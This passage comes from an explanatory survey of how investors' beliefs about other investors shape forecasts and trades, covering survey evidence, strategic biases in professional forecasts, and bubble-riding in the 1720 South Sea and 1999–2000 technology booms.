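Gorodnichenko and Yin describe a less obvious way that expecting others to be optimistic can reduce buying. Suppose one investor thinks others value a share at 120, another thinks they value it at 100, and the price turns out to be 110. The price is lower than the first investor expected, so she lowers her estimate of the share's value. It is higher than the second expected, so she raises hers. As a result, the first investor buys less than the second.

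This reasoning applies to investors who act too late to profit from other people's buying. In the American sample, participants thought they took an average of 15.5 days to react to important news and that others took 8.7 days. Fewer than a quarter thought they were faster than others. Among those who considered themselves slower, each additional point they expected others to forecast reduced their share in stocks by 2.1 points. Among the rest, the estimated effect was zero. These estimates are tentative because the groups were small, but they support the idea that the response depends on whether people think they can act first. The Barclays clients managed their own investments and traded frequently, so more of them may have believed they could act first.

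Investors' answers may also depend on the type of question. Gorodnichenko and Yin asked their participants to imagine that the S&P 500 had risen 20 per cent in three months. On average, participants said they would increase their investment in stocks by 19 per cent and expected others to increase theirs by 28 per cent. If others did nothing, they said they would increase their own by only 16 per cent. In this hypothetical case they tended to follow the crowd, as the Barclays clients did, although their reported holdings suggested the opposite. The comparison is loose because the hypothetical question concerned what other investors would do, not what those investors expected.

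### How well investors know each other's views

Second-order beliefs can influence decisions even when they are wrong, as they often were in the Barclays panel. In every round, a majority of participants were optimistic about the next quarter, but they believed that other investors were much gloomier. Merkle reports that individual estimates of others' beliefs were "mostly worse than a random guess".

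The average guess was much more accurate in the American sample. Participants guessed on average that others expected a rise of 3.8 per cent, and the actual average expectation was 3.4 per cent. But individual guesses had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so many were far off and the errors largely cancelled. Investors have only their own guesses, so they don't benefit from this cancelling, although the average guess of a large group may be useful to a researcher.

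Egan and colleagues found two biases that psychologists have observed in many other settings. One is the false consensus effect, in which people who hold an opinion give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who don't. This can occur even if everybody underestimates how optimistic others are. Suppose 60 per cent of investors are optimistic, but optimists guess 45 per cent and pessimists guess 30 per cent. Both guesses are too low, but each group still gives a higher estimate for its own view than the other group does.

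Some of this projection is reasonable. In the earlier example with equally precise public and private signals, an investor whose own estimate was 10 higher should have expected other people's estimates to be 5 higher. In Gorodnichenko and Yin's sample, people whose own forecasts were 10 points higher thought other investors' forecasts were 6.9 points higher. A slope of this size does not by itself prove bias, because sensible investors with accurate private information would show one too. That explanation works less well for estimates that are worse than random guesses.

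The bias blind spot is the tendency to notice biases in other people but not in oneself. Participants in the Barclays panel thought their own expectations had a more rational basis than other investors'. They also believed surprisingly many others held very unlikely expectations. Shiller's respondents may have had the same tendency, given how many thought other people were both too optimistic and too pessimistic.

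Merkle reports that false consensus was stronger among people who agreed with the prevailing market mood, and the blind spot was stronger among those who disagreed with it. Someone who thinks the crowd is biased can keep her minority opinion without worrying that others know something she doesn't. People who considered others biased also gave much less weight to others' expectations when investing.

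These errors limit what the average investor can gain by trying to predict the crowd. Anyone who can predict it accurately may have an opportunity, since few rivals could make the same forecast. But even an accurate estimate of other people's opinions is useful only if those people trade on them or the price has not yet adjusted to them.

### From answers to trades

None of these surveys measured third-order or higher beliefs. Gorodnichenko and Yin argue that such beliefs probably matter little for most people. Their participants also played the number game, and only about 10 per cent guessed below 14.8, the level-3 answer. But an investor who does badly in the number game may still think carefully about other buyers.

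Survey questions about stock prices do not cleanly separate first-order from second-order beliefs. To forecast the S&P 500 well for next year, an investor has to consider what buyers will be thinking then. If the investor is asked what others expect of the index, those expectations may include forecasts of what still other investors will think. Questions about dividends or company profits would separate the two more cleanly, but they would not measure the price expectations that short-horizon traders act on.

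The other questions in a survey can also affect the answers. Shiller's respondents forecast returns over several periods, from one month to ten years. After a good year for the market, they expected high returns for the next month but somewhat low returns for the next year. In surveys that ask only about the next six or twelve months, investors usually expect high returns after a good year. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan suggest that people asked about a single longer period may answer with their short-term view. If so, surveys that ask about the same period may measure different beliefs.

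Connecting survey answers to trades is harder still. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan found that asset managers, hedge funds and other investors held more futures on the Dow Jones index in quarters when Shiller's respondents expected higher returns over the next month. The correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.02 for expected returns over the next year. This fits the idea that people trade on their short-term expectations. But Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan could not match individual respondents to their trades, so respondents and futures buyers may have reacted separately to the same news.

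*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) matched wealthy American investors' survey answers to their portfolios. People who expected higher returns held more stocks, but the differences were small on average, and changes in their beliefs did not predict when they would trade. Merkle found something similar in the Barclays accounts. Expectations of risk and return helped explain how risky a person's portfolio was, but were much worse at predicting individual purchases and sales, which also depended on things like a need for cash. Both studies used investors' expectations of the market itself, so they do not show how closely trades follow beliefs about other investors.

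## Forecast records: do professionals forecast to be right or to be noticed?

Economists at banks, consulting firms and research institutes publish predictions of growth, interest rates and share prices under their own names, and clients and employers can see how those predictions turn out. This gives researchers thousands of dated forecasts to compare with outcomes. But unlike most people who answer surveys, professional forecasters often gain by giving one answer rather than another. A forecaster who wants a promotion or publicity may do better by publishing a number that isn't her best estimate.

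Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, worked out how the forecaster would change her forecast in two cases. In the earlier example, which fits their model, the public signal is 100, her private signal is 120 and the two are equally precise, so her best estimate is 110. She can't affect the outcome, and she cares only about how the forecast benefits her, not how readers invest.

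### Looking well informed

In the first case, clients want to know how good her information is. They cannot see her private signal, but they can work it out if they think her forecast is honest. An honest forecast of 110, for example, must have come from a signal of 120. Once they learn the outcome, they compare it with the signal they inferred, and a smaller gap raises their opinion of her.

She expects the outcome to be 110, so she wants clients to think her signal was 110. An honest forecaster with a signal of 110 would publish 105, so she publishes 105. If the outcome is 110, her signal looks exactly right, whereas an honest forecast of 110 would have made it look wrong by 10. Economists call this shading, or herding when the public figure is the consensus (the average of published forecasts).

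If clients scored her only on the distance between forecast and outcome, 110 would be her best choice, so a simple fear of being wrong would not produce this result. She benefits from shading her forecast because clients try to infer the information behind it.

Clients who understand this will stop taking her forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium then reveals her signal exactly, because she would always want to imitate someone with a slightly different signal. Her forecasts become vague. In one equilibrium, she publishes one number for every signal above 100 and another for every signal below it. If the public and private signals both have errors with a standard deviation of 20, the two numbers are 111.3 and 88.7, so she publishes 111.3 whether her signal is 101 or 150. These forecasts are unbiased but less accurate than honest ones.

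### Coming first

In the second case, many forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest, and those who tie share it. Suppose her rivals all forecast honestly. The public signal pulls their forecasts towards 100, so fewer of them will be right the further the outcome is from 100. If the errors are again 20, she thinks an outcome of 120 is 22 per cent less likely than one of 110. But 31 per cent fewer rivals would have forecast 120 correctly, so her expected winnings are 13 per cent higher if she publishes 120 than if she publishes 110.

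If her rivals all published their raw signals too, their forecasts would centre on the outcome wherever it fell. She would gain nothing by moving away from the crowd and would go back to 110. The equilibrium lies in between. With a and b again as the precision of the public and private signals, the weight on the private signal is

(√(b² + 4ab) − b)/(2a)

which is 0.618 when the two are equal. She publishes 112.4, exaggerating what her private signal tells her. Economists also call this anti-herding.

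| Her aim | Weight on private signal | Forecast | Average outcome after such a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 110 | 110 |
| Looking well informed to trusting clients | 0.25 | 105 | 110 |
| Coming first in a large contest | 0.618 | 112.4 | 110 |

The first case assumes that the forecaster knows no more about her own talent than her clients do. If she knows she is good, concern for her reputation can make her exaggerate too, because well-informed people's estimates tend to be further from the public estimate. Bold forecasts therefore don't prove that forecasters are competing in a contest.

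### Employers, age and careers

Laster, Bennett and Geoum argue in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999) that a contest can lead forecasters to make different predictions even when nobody has private information. Suppose 50 forecasters agree that growth next year has a 40 per cent chance of being 2 per cent, a 20 per cent chance each of being 1 or 3 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance each of being 0 or 4 per cent. Those who forecast correctly split a prize. If everyone forecasts 2, each can expect 0.8 per cent of the prize, while someone who switches to 4 has a 10 per cent chance of winning all of it. Forecasters keep switching until 20 predict 2 per cent, ten each predict 1 and 3, and five each predict 0 and 4. Everyone can then expect 2 per cent of the prize. If employers also reward accuracy, forecasts move back towards 2.

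An independent consultant can win clients by topping a published ranking, while a manufacturer mainly wants a forecast for its own planning. Laster and colleagues tested whether this difference in incentives affects forecasts, using 1,197 predictions of the next year's US economic growth that 129 firms made between 1976 and 1995 for the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Independent forecasters differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, compared with 0.37 points for industrial corporations. Banks were also close to the consensus, and securities firms were further away.

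The type of employer explained about 10 per cent of the variation in these distances but less than 1 per cent of the variation in whether forecasts were high or low. This fits forecasters seeking publicity better than forecasters predicting whatever would suit their industry. Independent forecasters also made the largest errors, as they would if they were giving up accuracy for attention. But they may simply have had fewer resources or more unusual models.

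Owen Lamont (2002) studied the forecasts that *Business Week* collects each year and found that older forecasters deviate more from the consensus. They may have less to lose from a conspicuous mistake, or they may have learned how good they are.

Inexperienced stock analysts have a career reason to be cautious. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that they were more likely than experienced analysts to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts of company earnings. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, which were far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, issued their forecasts later and revised them more often.

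Analysts may also stay close to the consensus because they have little to add. Michael Clement and Senyo Tse found in 2005 that analysts with better past accuracy were more likely to make bold forecasts, and that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Experienced analysts may therefore be bolder partly because they know more, not only because they feel secure in their jobs.

Analysts can also gain by pleasing their employers. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage, but that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus made better career moves. Optimism mattered more and accuracy less when an analyst covered a company whose shares her own firm had helped to sell. This motive biases many forecasts in the same direction, so averaging them does not remove the bias.

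### When nobody can check the forecast

If forecasters follow the consensus only to protect their reputations, they should stop when outsiders cannot see their individual answers. A monthly survey by the Centre for European Economic Research (ZEW) in Mannheim comes close to testing this. ZEW asks professionals at German banks, institutional investors and large companies whether share prices will rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months. It publishes only the balance, which is the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists.

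In *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, a 2009 discussion paper, Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf analysed the answers of 453 forecasters from December 1991 to October 2008, with more than 34,000 answers for each of the US and German markets. They used the previous month's balance as a proxy for what a forecaster expected the others to say this month, and estimated how it affected her own answer, controlling for her previous answer, recent returns, interest rates and other economic data.

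A rise of two standard deviations in the US balance, from about −10 to +44, made an individual 13.8 percentage points more likely to predict a rise, from an average of 38.9 per cent. For the German market, the increase was 6.1 points, from an average of 62.2 per cent.

Portfolio managers and others whose pay probably depends on beating a benchmark responded most strongly to the balance. Its effect on them was about 10 per cent larger in US forecasts and 15 per cent larger in German ones. For company treasurers and finance chiefs, the effect was about 20 per cent smaller in US forecasts and 30 per cent smaller in German ones. Younger forecasters also responded more than older ones.

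Rangvid and colleagues rule out concern for reputation because individual answers were secret. They also found no sign that a high balance predicted high returns; if anything, lower returns followed. They conclude that forecasters probably look to the consensus because they expect other people's opinions to move prices, as in Keynes's contest.

This is indirect evidence, because nobody asked the forecasters what they expected others to say. News that raised the balance last month could still be influencing people this month, even if they never looked at the balance. The effect was also strong only from 1991 to 2001, when the balance tended to rise. From 2002 to 2008, it had the opposite sign and was statistically insignificant. Rangvid and colleagues suggest that opinion distorts prices more on the way up, because buying shares is easier than betting against them.

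Secrecy may not remove every professional motive either, because a forecaster can save effort by sending ZEW the number she has already given her clients. The differences between portfolio managers and treasurers are harder to explain by shared news, but portfolio managers may follow market opinion more closely as part of their work.

### Different motives, the same forecast

A forecaster who receives a private signal of 120 and publishes 112.4 may be exaggerating to win a contest, or she may be honest but overconfident. If she believes her private signal is 1.6 times as precise as the public one, when the two are equally precise, 112.4 is her best estimate. An exaggerating forecaster and an overconfident one will publish identical numbers after every signal, so comparing their forecasts with outcomes cannot distinguish them.

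The same problem arises with a forecast of 105. A forecaster who shades her forecast for the sake of her reputation will publish it, but so will an honest one who thinks her signal is only a third as precise as the public one. Another forecaster might publish 105 because she is reporting the average estimate she expects, which is also 105 in this example.

Similar forecasts alone are not evidence of herding. Clements (2015) points out in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* that people who share information will make similar forecasts whether or not they look at the consensus. Honest forecasts can also look too cautious in hindsight. In the example, they average only 110 when the outcome is 120.

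A better test is whether a forecaster's distance from the consensus predicts her error. If people above the consensus tend to forecast too high and people below it too low, they are giving their own information too much weight, while the opposite pattern means they give it too little. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most earlier studies found too much weight, most clearly in forecasts of company earnings. But a surprise such as a recession makes everyone wrong in the same direction, so 50 forecasts from one year provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones would.

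Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, applied this test to forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar, using data up to December 2024. Each of the main currencies had an average of 40 to 50 forecasters, most of them at investment banks. For each forecaster with enough data, they tested for a link between the forecaster's errors and distance from the consensus. They found no clear link in 51 per cent of cases, exaggeration in about 31 per cent and herding in about 18 per cent.

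Another of Allayioti and Garratt's tests seemed to show much more herding. They checked whether forecasters above the consensus later revised their forecasts down, and whether those below it revised up. Forecasters did so in 86 per cent of cases, but in only 44 per cent when Allayioti and Garratt used an older consensus, which forecasters would certainly have seen. Random error can produce such revisions, because someone whose forecast is unusually high by mistake will probably make a less extreme one next time, even if she ignores everybody else.

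Allayioti and Garratt distinguish an honest forecaster with a bad model from one who deliberately shifts her forecast. They test for errors tied to the consensus because a bad model would not necessarily produce that pattern. But overconfidence can also produce it. They attribute most of the differences between forecasters to varied views, noise and overreaction rather than to herding.

The pattern may also depend on what people are forecasting. In a monthly panel of Japanese forecasters, *Financial Markets Forecasts Revisited* (Fujiwara, Ichiue and colleagues, 2012) found signs of herding in stock forecasts and of boldness in bond forecasts.

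To tell whether forecasters want to be right or to be noticed, researchers need a case where the reward changes but the forecaster's information doesn't. They can create one in a laboratory, where they also know what each person saw. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani asked people to send reports to evaluators, who judged how well informed the senders were. As the theory predicts, reports were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, because people had less of a shared expectation to adjust their reports towards. Outside the laboratory, it would be useful to compare forecasts that the same person makes anonymously and under her own name.

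### Reading beliefs from a consensus

A consensus can be a good forecast even if many of the forecasts in it are distorted. In the Blue Chip data, the consensus beat 37 of the 38 firms with long enough records. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 22 per cent below the average firm's. Four firms beat it between 1977 and 1986 and ten between 1987 and 1995, but none did so in both periods.

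Exaggeration can make the average forecast more accurate. When the outcome is 120, contest forecasts average 112.4, closer than the honest average of 110. Private errors cancel out across a large group, so private signals can safely have more weight in the average than any one forecaster should give them.

Individual forecasters are easy to beat in some markets. In Allayioti and Garratt's data, the typical error of the average one-month currency forecast was 30 to 53 per cent larger than that of predicting no change.

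An investor trying to anticipate other investors uses the consensus differently, to learn what they believe. If the average belief is 110, the consensus will be 105 when forecasters are shading and 112.4 when they are competing for a prize. She can recover 110 from either figure if she knows how much weight forecasters gave their private signals, but estimating that weight from past errors is risky. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, found that many apparent patterns in forecast errors did not help to predict later errors. An exception was a consistent bias in interest-rate forecasts.

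The spread of forecasts is also a poor guide to disagreement. In Laster and colleagues' model, contestants who agree completely about the odds can publish forecasts anywhere from 0 to 4 per cent. In the example with private errors of 20, honest forecasts would have a standard deviation of 10 around their average. Shading would reduce it to 5 and a contest would raise it to 12.4, although the forecasters' beliefs would be equally far apart in all three cases.

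## Trading records: do professionals ride overpriced markets?

A trader who buys at the wrong price loses money, while a forecaster risks little by publishing a number she doesn't believe. Trading records are therefore better evidence than forecasts of what professionals are willing to act on, although they rarely show why. The most useful records come from periods when prices rose far above any plausible fundamental value, because an informed investor who buys then may be riding the bubble.

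### Reasons to buy an overpriced share

Backward induction suggests that no informed trader should ride an overpriced market. As in Moinas and Pouget's experiment, the last possible buyer should refuse to overpay, and so should everyone before her. But the argument holds only if traders know the final date and trust each other to reason this way.

Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama held that informed traders sell overpriced assets until the price is right, as *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) describes. Economists have since found reasons why these traders might hold back. Overpricing can get worse before it ends, shares can be hard to borrow, and clients may withdraw their money after temporary losses. These obstacles don't explain why a trader would own an overpriced share instead of just avoiding it.

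In 1990, Bradford De Long and three colleagues argued that informed traders may buy overpriced shares because other investors chase recent price rises. Suppose good news raises a share's value from 100 to 110. Trend-followers will buy tomorrow, and their demand will set tomorrow's price at 110 plus half of today's rise. If the price goes to 110 today, it will be 115 tomorrow, so informed traders buy today. Their buying raises today's price, which attracts more trend-followers. Today's price stops rising at 120, because tomorrow's price will then also be 120 (110 plus half of 20).

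The informed traders have doubled the effect of the news. Those who bought below 120 profit by selling to the trend-followers, and the price later returns to 110. An informed trader who buys at 120 gains nothing, because others have already acted on the same forecast.

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier proposed a different reason in 2003. In their model, traders discover the overpricing at different times, and no single trader has enough money to correct it. Each has to decide how long to stay invested while the price is still rising.

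Suppose a trader thinks a share is worth 100. The price will rise by another 5 per cent this month if the bubble survives and fall to 100 if it bursts. Ignoring interest and any dislike of risk, her choice depends on the price now:

| Price now | Gain if the bubble survives | Loss if it bursts | Staying in pays if the chance of a burst is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 5.5 | 10 | 35% |
| 125 | 6.25 | 25 | 20% |
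| 150 | 7.5 | 50 | 13% |
| 200 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The chance of a burst depends on when the other traders sell. Imagine ten equal groups of traders who notice the overpricing one month apart, and a price that collapses once five groups have sold. Everyone waits the same number of months after noticing. When a trader's turn to sell comes and the price has not collapsed, her group must be one of the first five to sell, but she doesn't know which. If it is the fifth, staying another month will cost her, so the chance of a burst is one in five. According to the table, she should stay in until the price is 125. (Groups that notice at different times also estimate the value differently, so she cannot work out her place in the queue from the price.)

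If eight groups had to sell before the price collapsed, the chance would be one in eight, and she would hold until the price reached about 154. The bubble can therefore grow for months after many traders have recognised it, because none of them knows how many others have. A public event that prompts everyone to sell at the same time can end it suddenly.

In both models, informed traders own overpriced shares, sell before most other investors, and profit at their expense. Researchers have looked for all three in records of holdings and trades.

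### Hedge funds in the technology boom

Brunnermeier and Nagel studied US technology shares from 1998 to 2000. In their slides on the study, they cite an estimate that internet share prices implied earnings growth of about 3,000 per cent in ten years, even if investors required no return over that time. They tracked 53 hedge fund managers through the shareholding reports that large institutions in the United States must file every quarter. They chose the managers from lists published before 1998, so that later success would not affect who was included.

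They defined technology shares as the 20% of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in about two years, then lost more than half the gain by the end of 2000.

| | Technology shares in hedge funds' stock portfolios | Technology shares in the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 (the peak) | 31% | 21% |

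The hedge funds nearly doubled the weight of technology shares in the third quarter of 1999, and those shares almost doubled in price over the next five months. The reports leave out short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, so the funds might also have been betting against the same shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked this by measuring how closely the funds' returns followed those of technology shares. They estimated that, after allowing for short positions, the largest managers had about 49 per cent of their stock investments in technology. Even funds that specialised in short selling did not start betting heavily against technology until the second half of 1999.

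Two of the largest managers took opposite approaches. Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares and had sold almost all its technology holdings by the end of 1999. Clients withdrew about a quarter of one Tiger fund's assets in the last three months of that year, and in March 2000 Tiger announced that it would close, just as technology prices began to fall. Soros Fund Management had also turned cautious, and its chief investment officer later said it had called the end of the internet bubble too early. But in the third quarter of 1999, it raised technology's share of its portfolio from less than 20 per cent to about 60 per cent. Soros attracted new money while prices rose and lost some of it afterwards, but it survived.

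The Soros case is unusually good evidence that professionals ride overpriced markets, because a manager who had called the market a bubble then bought much more of it. Tiger's case shows how being right too soon could hurt a fund. Keynes had warned that investors who ignored the crowd would get little mercy from their employers.

The funds also sold many shares before prices fell. One quarter before a technology company's share price peaked, the hedge funds owned on average 0.54 per cent of its shares. By the end of the quarter in which the price peaked, they owned 0.40 per cent, and they sold more after that. Brunnermeier and Nagel built portfolios that copied the funds' reported holdings and compared their returns with those of shares of similar size, price relative to sales and recent performance. In the quarter after each report, the technology portfolio beat its comparison shares by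 4.5 per cent. The funds' other Nasdaq shares beat theirs by 0.6 per cent, and their shares on other US exchanges by 0.2 per cent.

Luck could explain some of this. The returns cover only 12 quarters, and the 4.5 per cent was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Five of the 53 managers held about 60 per cent of the sample's stock at the start, so the results depend on a few large decisions. The hedge funds in the sample owned only about 0.3 per cent of the US stock market, too little to show that they drove prices.

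### A bank in the South Sea bubble

Shares in Britain's South Sea Company soared and then collapsed in 1720, and Isaac Newton lost heavily in them. Hoare's, a small London bank, kept records of its daily trades in the shares. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) reports that the bank made more than £28,000 in profit, at a time when £200 a year was a comfortable middle-class income.

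Temin and Voth's *Banking as an Emerging Technology* (2006), another study of the bank's accounts, shows how large the position was. On 24 June 1720, South Sea shares made up 14 per cent of the assets on the bank's books, where they were recorded at roughly what the bank had paid, about £250 each. At the previous day's market price of £765, they would have made up about a third. The partners had less than £40,000 of their own capital in the bank that year and were personally liable for all its debts. They sold while prices were still high, and in November 1721 took more than £27,000 of trading profits out of the bank.

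Temin and Voth found numerous signs that the bank considered the shares overvalued while it was buying and holding them. Limits on short selling cannot explain why it owned them. Pressure from clients might have pushed a modern fund manager to follow the market, but the bank's partners were investing for themselves. In the abstract of a working-paper version, Temin and Voth conclude that informed investors may attack a bubble only when some event prompts them to act together. This fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, but the bank's ledgers record what it did, not what it expected other investors to do.

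The bubble also attracted the trend-followers that De Long and his colleagues' model assumes. *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, a study of investors who bought with bank loans in 1720, found that these borrowers were more likely to buy shares that had recently risen, and that they did worse than other investors. Many of them had owned no shares in the previous five years.

Thomas Guy, the founder of Guy's Hospital in London, took the opposite approach to Hoare's. He thought the shares were overpriced and sold his at an average of about £420. Financial History (2018) notes that this was more than four times what he had paid, but only about half the later peak. Guy also sold call options, which gave others the right to buy shares from him at a fixed price, and lost money on them because they expired about a month too soon, before the price fell. He was right about the value and made a large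 profit, but he would have made more if he had also predicted how long others would keep buying.

The cases of Hoare's, Guy and Newton cannot show how often informed investors rode the bubble successfully. Historians have studied Hoare's partly because it survived and kept its ledgers, and a bank that had held its shares a few months longer might have left no records. The bank's profit proves that riding the bubble was possible, but not that an investor in early 1720 should have expected to make money by trying.

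### Who bought technology shares, and who sold

The hedge funds in Brunnermeier and Nagel's study were too small to show what professional investors did as a group. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011) covered a much larger part of the market, including 688 hedge fund firms. It used quarterly holdings to study the long run and Nasdaq's records of individual trades to study the days around the peak. The trade records identified the brokers on each side, so the researchers could usually tell whether an order came from an institution or an individual.

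They then measured who had chosen to add technology shares, leaving out increases that came only from rising prices. They counted mutual funds' purchases with new client money as the clients' decisions.

| Share of net technology purchases | January 1997 to March 2000 | The following year |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, by their own choice | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19.4% | 14.6% |
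| Individuals, directly | 17.0% | 49.0% |

Institutions made only 31 per cent of the purchases of other shares in the first period, so their size alone does not explain their dominance in technology. Individuals, whom the financial press had often blamed for the boom, dominated the buying of shares in the smallest companies, but these made up very little of the market's value.

Institutional buying through Nasdaq brokers peaked on 7 March 2000, two days before the technology index did. From 8 March to the end of April, the main institutional groups sold shares worth 0.87 per cent of the sector's value. Individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, kept buying. The index fell by 32 per cent between 27 March and 28 April.

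Griffin and colleagues concluded that institutions had driven both the rise and the fall, and that the pattern fitted Abreu and Brunnermeier's model best. The timing resembles a rush by informed traders to get out, but independent investment advisers bought large amounts of technology shares in the two quarters after the peak. Institutions still made more than a third of net purchases over the following year. Many professionals either misjudged the timing or never planned to sell.

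### Optimism and momentum

Professionals who bought near the top may have sincerely believed in technology companies. Griffin and colleagues tested this in several ways and found that, among the largest firms, the shares institutions had bought most heavily relative to individuals fell the most after the peak. This suggests that institutions did not have better information about these companies' prospects. It does not rule out optimism, because mistaken optimists would have bought the same shares and suffered the same losses.

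A better test used six subsidiaries whose share prices were clearly too high. In each case, the parent company had sold part of the subsidiary on the stock market and kept the rest. The market then valued the parent's remaining stake at more than the entire parent. If the stake was worth 100 and the parent 80, the market was valuing the parent's other businesses at minus 20. An investor who wanted the subsidiary's shares could have bought them more cheaply through the parent.

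Institutions nevertheless bought an average of 1.5 per cent of each subsidiary's value between 60 and 12 days before the overpricing ended, then started selling while customers of discount brokers were still buying. Optimism about technology doesn't explain the institutions' purchases well, since they could have bought the cheaper alternative. But six companies are a small sample, and the institutions that bought may not have noticed the discrepancy.

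Professionals could also have been following momentum, buying shares that had risen and selling those that had fallen, without any view of what the shares were worth or what other investors would do. Griffin, Harris and Topaloglu (2003), in *Investor Behavior over the Rise and Fall of Nasdaq*, found that institutions bought from individuals on the day after the market rose and sold after it fell. A trader following that rule would have bought during the boom and sold soon after the peak, much as someone deliberately riding the bubble would have.

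The trades around the peaks of individual shares fit this explanation quite well. Institutions bought in the month before the average peak and sold in the month after it, but in the largest companies they started selling only on the day after the peak. Identifying the peak in hindsight also makes traders look prescient. Institutional orders and prices tended to move together from day to day, so institutions would probably appear as buyers before the peak and sellers after it even if nobody had predicted it. The correlation was present on days without company news, so institutions were probably not just reacting faster to published news.

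The hedge funds' returns are harder to attribute to momentum, because Brunnermeier and Nagel compared the funds' shares with others that had performed similarly over the previous six months. A more complicated trend-following method could still explain the returns. Brunnermeier and Nagel suggest that such methods may work by indirectly forecasting other investors' moods. A fund could then profit from the beauty contest without its managers thinking about anyone else's beliefs.

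### Recommendations and short-term holders

Stock analysts' recommendations provide another test, one that does not depend on a single boom. In Allen and colleagues' model, short-horizon traders give public information too much weight, so prices move slowly towards fundamental value. If this happens in real markets, it should be most visible in shares whose owners trade often.

In *Short-Term Institutions, Analyst Recommendations, and Mispricing*, Cremers, Pareek and Sautner (2021) tested this with US shares and confirmed their main results in other countries. They measured how quickly each company's institutional investors usually replaced the shares in their portfolios. They used changes in analysts' recommendations as the public signal, because investors follow these changes closely and they often contain little new information about a company. For example, when the analyst Meredith Whitney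 downgraded Citigroup during the financial crisis, the bank's shares fell sharply, although she seemed to be repeating what other analysts had already written. Investors may have sold because they expected her to change other people's minds.

When analysts changed their recommendations, shares with more short-term institutional owners reacted more strongly and then drifted further in the same direction. Short-term institutions bought after upgrades and sold after downgrades for a while, but reversed these trades over the next year, and prices reversed too. Among the shares with the most short-term owners, Cremers and colleagues tested a strategy of buying those that analysts liked least and selling those they liked most. This bet against the crowd, made after the first reaction, earned 8.3 per cent a year after adjustment for five common sources of return.

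The drift supports the prediction of slow adjustment, but the basic model does not explain the later reversal. In that model, if a share is worth 120, its price might jump from 100 to 110 on good public news and then drift up to 120, or jump to 125 and drift back down. It would not jump, rise further and then fall after a single piece of news. Traders who bought after an upgrade because they expected others to follow could produce that pattern, as in De Long and his colleagues' model.

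Short-term institutions might instead use analysts as a cheap source of research, in which case they would trade on recommendations without thinking about other investors. Cremers and colleagues give four reasons to doubt this:

- The reversals were larger when recommendations came out around earnings announcements, when investors had other information and should have needed analysts less.
- They were also larger for companies that were difficult to value, where investors' private information was less accurate.
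- Drift was stronger where short-term institutions owned more of the shares. If they were only using analysts for research, more drift would be expected in shares held by slower, long-term investors.
- Short-term institutions kept trading in the direction of the recommendation after its release and later reversed, instead of trading once when it came out.

The second reason is weak, since investors who rely on analysts for research would probably do so most when a company is hard to value. The fourth is more persuasive because the trades match the rise and fall in prices. But short-term institutions choose which shares to own, and may prefer those whose prices already tend to overreact. The study therefore links short-term ownership to drift and reversal without proving that such owners cause them.

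### AI shares in 2026

Investors disagree about AI shares, and the outcome is still unknown. Wiggins (2026), in *Short-Term Market Moves Won’t Give Us the Answers on AI*, attributes the sharp swings in their prices to two groups. Short-term traders bet on how others will react to news, whether or not the news matters. Investors who care about fundamental value are very uncertain about it and overreact to new information. Both groups may buy after the same good news, so their trades look alike.

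Owen Lamont, who with Thaler identified the six overpriced subsidiaries, now manages money at Acadian Asset Management. In January 2026, he said the US stock market was not in an AI bubble. He looks for four signs of a bubble: high valuations, bubble-like beliefs, inflows of new money, and companies issuing shares. Only share issuance was missing in January. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reported in November that Lamont had changed his mind.

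Lamont calculated that US companies issued $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back in the year to 12 November. But $2.2 trillion of this came from the rocket company SpaceX, because his method counts its entire market value when it joined the stock market in June. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, compared with net buybacks of $69 billion a year earlier. Lamont said the market might be overvalued, but not absurdly so.

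Lamont regards company executives as informed investors who issue shares when they think the price is too high. They may also issue shares to raise money for data centres. When Lichtenberg asked which explanation he favoured, Lamont said, "I'm not sure. Could be both."

Fund managers' decisions are just as ambiguous. In Bank of America's November survey, the net proportion holding more technology shares than their benchmark fell from 37 to 12 per cent, the largest monthly drop since 2006. Managers who sold may have lowered their earnings forecasts, or they may have expected other investors to sell and tried to sell first. Those who kept their shares may believe that the companies are worth the price, or only that someone will pay more next month. A fall in prices without bad news about earnings would help distinguish these two groups, because it would give the first a reason to buy more and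 the second a reason to sell.

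## Return records: how fast trading advantages fade

To learn how long a trading advantage lasts, researchers have to follow a method's returns for years, from before most investors knew about it until long afterwards. If the method appeared in an academic journal, they can use the publication date as the approximate date it became public.

### Before and after publication

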